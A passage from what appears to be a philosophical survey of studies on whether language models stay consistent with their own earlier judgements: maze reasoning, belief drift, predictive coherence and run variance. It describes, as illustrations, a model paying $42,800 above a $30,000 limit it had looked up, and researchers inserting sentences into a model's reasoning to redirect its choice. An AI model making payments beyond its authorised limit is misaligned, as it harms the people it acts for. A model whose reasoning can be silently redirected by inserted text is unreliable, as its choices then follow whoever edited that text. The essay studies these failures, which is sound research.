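In a larger set of measurements, the researchers interrupted the model's reasoning at many points before each move, made it pick a direction, and in some decisions also asked it six questions about its current state. They recorded 682 changes in the direction it favoured. Only 14 of these coincided with any of the six answers going from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In 161 cases the model switched from a best move to a worse one, and in 66 of those all six answers stayed correct, so it could evidently abandon a good move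 while still keeping track of the maze.

This resembles the failure Titelbaum warned about, in which the starting points of reasoning shift before the reasoning is finished, except that here the reported facts mostly stayed the same while the conclusion changed. The model never requested the facts or said beforehand how it would use them, so the study shows a mismatch between reports and actions but not whether any earlier judgement was involved. Because each step started afresh, the study also could not test consistency from one move to the next.

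### Beliefs that drift in a predictable direction

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether a model's present confidence predicts which way its confidence will move, which it should not do if the model's later beliefs obey the martingale property. The score is the slope of a line fitted to many cases, with the change in belief plotted against the starting belief. A score of 0.1 means that if a model starts out 0.5 more confident in one claim than in another, its confidence in the first will on average rise by 0.05 more than its confidence in the second. A positive score therefore means that the model tends to become more confident in what it already believes as it reasons.

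Researchers tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick on forecasting questions, contested opinions from an internet forum, and decisions about whether a conference should accept a paper. They ran each model under three conditions: no special instructions, instructions to think critically, and instructions to stick to its first view. GPT-4o read the reasoning and scored the belief expressed at each stage from 0 to 1.

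When the models reasoned alone, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions had a positive score. The average score was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for contested opinions. In all three exceptions, the model was making decisions about papers and had been told to stick to its first view. When two copies of a model debated a forecast, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero.

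Random errors in GPT-4o's readings cannot easily explain the positive scores, because reading a starting belief as too high makes the change that follows look too low, which pushes the score below zero. Systematic error is a greater concern, because models may open with cautious phrases and end with firm ones, and a judge could mistake the change of tone for a change of belief. GPT-4o's scores agreed fairly well with those of two human judges (correlations of 0.88 and 0.72), but people could make the same mistake.

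He and colleagues found that higher scores were associated with less accurate forecasts, which suggests the drift does some harm. They did not find the same relationship for decisions about papers. The study concerns how models respond to their own reasoning, and leaves their response to new outside evidence for later work. It does not show a model requesting information, receiving it or failing to use it. Like the simpler martingale tests, the score does not detect an agent that never changes its mind.

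### Predictions about later predictions

An assessor can also test whether a model's current prediction agrees with the predictions it expects to make after learning more. In *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026) do this without collecting new data. They have the model predict the next observation, draw one at random from that prediction, update the model on it, and record the new prediction. After many rounds, they compare the average of the new predictions with the original prediction.

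Suppose a model has a credence of 0.4 that the machine part is faulty and expects a "faulty" result 42% of the time. If it would in fact move to 0.9 after "faulty" and to 0.2 after "sound", its average later credence is

0.42 × 0.9 + 0.58 × 0.2 = 0.494.

The shift of 0.094 is a systematic inconsistency. Reason and colleagues prove that, when each side's losses are limited, the largest share of the model's wealth a bookie can be sure of winning is D / (1 + D), where D is the distance between the two predictions. Here that share is about 8.6%.

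They also propose an "incoherence ratio", which divides the square of the systematic shift by the variance of the model's responses to the different observations. In the example this is 0.0088 / 0.119, or about 0.07. The ratio can be used to compare models that make large and small updates fairly.

Some inconsistencies don't affect what the model does. A model is "action coherent" if replacing its current prediction with the average of its later ones wouldn't change which act it chooses. If our agent had to choose between running the machine and replacing the part straight away, it would replace the part whether its credence was 0.4 or 0.494. Replacing the part is worth 70, while running the machine would be worth 60 at the first credence and 50.6 at the second.

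The experiments concern approximate statistical models that choose which data to collect. Several formulas for the value of an observation are equivalent when a model is coherent, but they selected different data for every approximate model in the study. This matters to the charge that an agent ignored information it had judged relevant, because the same model can rate one observation as the most informative by one formula and a different observation by another, and it then has no single judgement of relevance. How much harm the disagreement does depends mainly on how accurate the model's predictions are. Reason and colleagues therefore call incoherence "a warning rather than a verdict".

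Other tests use bets to check a model's forecasts against one another. Paleka, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, asked models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the probabilities of related events, and calculated how much a trader could gain from any conflict between the answers. For example, if a model gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning the same election, the trader can profit whoever wins. Models with more consistent forecasts also tended to be more accurate.

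All these forecasts were made at one time. Some of the checks use conditional probabilities, such as the chance of a recession if interest rates rise, but a model whose answers are perfectly consistent today can still fail to adopt that conditional probability when rates do rise. Testing this would require asking the model again after telling it that rates had risen.

### Variation between runs

Studies of language models also use "incoherence" in another sense. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's research programme, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave models including Claude Sonnet 4 and o3-mini the same problems many times. They divided the models' error into bias, the part that stays the same in every run, and variance, the part that changes between runs. They measured incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance, and found that it tended to rise as the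 models reasoned for longer.

An agent can be incoherent in this sense without ever going against its own judgement. Suppose that in half of its runs a model decides the machine test is reliable, buys it and follows the result. In the other half it decides the test is worthless and replaces the part without buying it. Its behaviour varies, but in each run it acts on its own judgement. Now suppose that in every run a model calls the test reliable, buys it, reads that the part is sound and replaces the part anyway. All its error is bias and none is variance, so it would score as perfectly coherent on the study's measure.

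The studies differ in what they compare, and only some of them follow one agent from an earlier point to a later one.

| Study | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Engländer and colleagues | What an agent sees and what it does later in the same run |
| Zhang and colleagues | A request and a later act in the same run, and separate runs with different facts |
| Lin and colleagues | Evidence and a later act in the same run, and separate runs with and without a record |
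| Okcu and colleagues | A move and the answers to separate queries about the same position |
| He and colleagues | Earlier and later beliefs in the same run, pooled over many questions |
| Reason and colleagues | One prediction and the average of many possible later ones |
| Paleka and colleagues | Answers to different questions at one time |
| Hägele and colleagues | Answers to the same question in separate runs |

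### Who holds the earlier judgement?

When a person asks for a test result and then ignores it, we usually know whom to criticise. If a language model does this, the possible targets of criticism include a single run, a group of runs, and the underlying model that produces them.

A single run is the most natural counterpart of a person over time. Its later steps can usually draw on a text that contains the request, the answer and much of the reasoning in between. They therefore largely meet Easwaran and Stern's conditions for a pressure to cohere, which are a shared goal and the ability to coordinate. They meet these conditions less well if the software deletes older text to save space, which is a form of forgetting. Steps that carry no memory between them, such as the moves in the maze, don't meet the conditions at all.

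The text is also an unreliable memory, because others can alter it. When Okcu and colleagues added a sentence to the model's reasoning stating that its second-favourite direction was correct, the model usually switched to that direction, and did so in 62.5% of cases even when it had given its eventual choice a probability of at least 95%. Adding a neutral sentence changed the favoured direction in fewer than 10% of cases. The model had no obvious way to tell the inserted sentence from its own reasoning, so its position was like that of the traveller to Shangri-La. An assessor should therefore check who wrote the text before holding the agent to it.

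Two separate runs are more like Christensen's officer and mechanic. If one run rates the test as reliable and another rates it as worthless, neither has had access to the other's output. They may share a goal, but they cannot coordinate unless someone passes messages between them. Their disagreement therefore does not show that either run reversed its own judgement.

If the question is about a disposition, the underlying model is the right thing to assess. Researchers can run a model from the same point on both possible results and observe what it does after each. Zhang and colleagues do much the same with their paired tasks. Nobody can rerun a person in this way, so a model's plan is in one respect easier to discover than a human's. This method reveals the kind of disposition that Pettigrew's dispositional version of conditionalization is about, but it does not show that the model endorsed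 any plan.

Even within one run, a model may have no settled judgement to depart from. *Role play with large language models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) discusses the game of twenty questions, in which a model says it has thought of an object and the user tries to guess it. If the user gives up and asks for the answer, the model names something that fits its earlier replies. If the user regenerates that answer, the model may name a different object that also fits. It never had a particular object in mind, although it said it did. Likewise, a model may write "I need to check the authorisation limit" because that kind of sentence usually comes at that point in such a task, without having a lasting view about what the limit would mean.

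This is a good reason not to rely on a single statement. An assessor can look for a more stable judgement by sampling many continuations from just after the request and asking in each what the agent would do with a limit of $30,000 and with one of $50,000. If nearly every continuation gives the right answers, the run had a judgement in the sense that matters for predicting its behaviour. If the answers are scattered, the run had no definite judgement to violate.

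### Whether rational norms apply to these systems

Most of these studies avoid the question of whether language models have beliefs. Okcu and colleagues treat "belief" and "preference" as descriptions of what they measure, and He and colleagues use "belief" for whatever a model's output expresses. For an interpretivist, this may be enough for belief, as long as the attributed beliefs make good sense of what the system is disposed to do. Someone who thinks belief requires understanding or experience will say that a model has no beliefs that could be coherent or incoherent.

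Part of the case for coherence holds whether or not a model believes anything. If a company lets a model set prices, and the model's predictions are open to a Dutch book, the company can lose money. Likewise, a model that ignores the limit it has just looked up will make bad payments. Coherence over time can therefore serve as a standard of quality for such a system, as accuracy does for a thermometer.

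Calling the system irrational is a stronger claim, because it implies that the system had its own view of what the information meant and failed to follow it. The arguments for conditionalization show what is wrong with a certain combination of credences and plans, but they cannot show that a given system has credences and plans. To attribute these to a system, an assessor needs evidence that its requests, answers and acts are coherent enough. But the more erratic a system is, the weaker the grounds for saying that it judged anything relevant in the first place.

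The case against a model would therefore be strongest if the model were otherwise reliable. Suppose a model nearly always refuses a payment above the limit when it can see the limit, and says in advance that it will refuse if the limit is too low. It then asks for the limit, reads $30,000, and pays $42,800. If it does this repeatedly, it cannot plausibly be excused on the grounds that it misunderstood the rule or had no stable judgement. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the models that best understood the rules also held back most often after asking.
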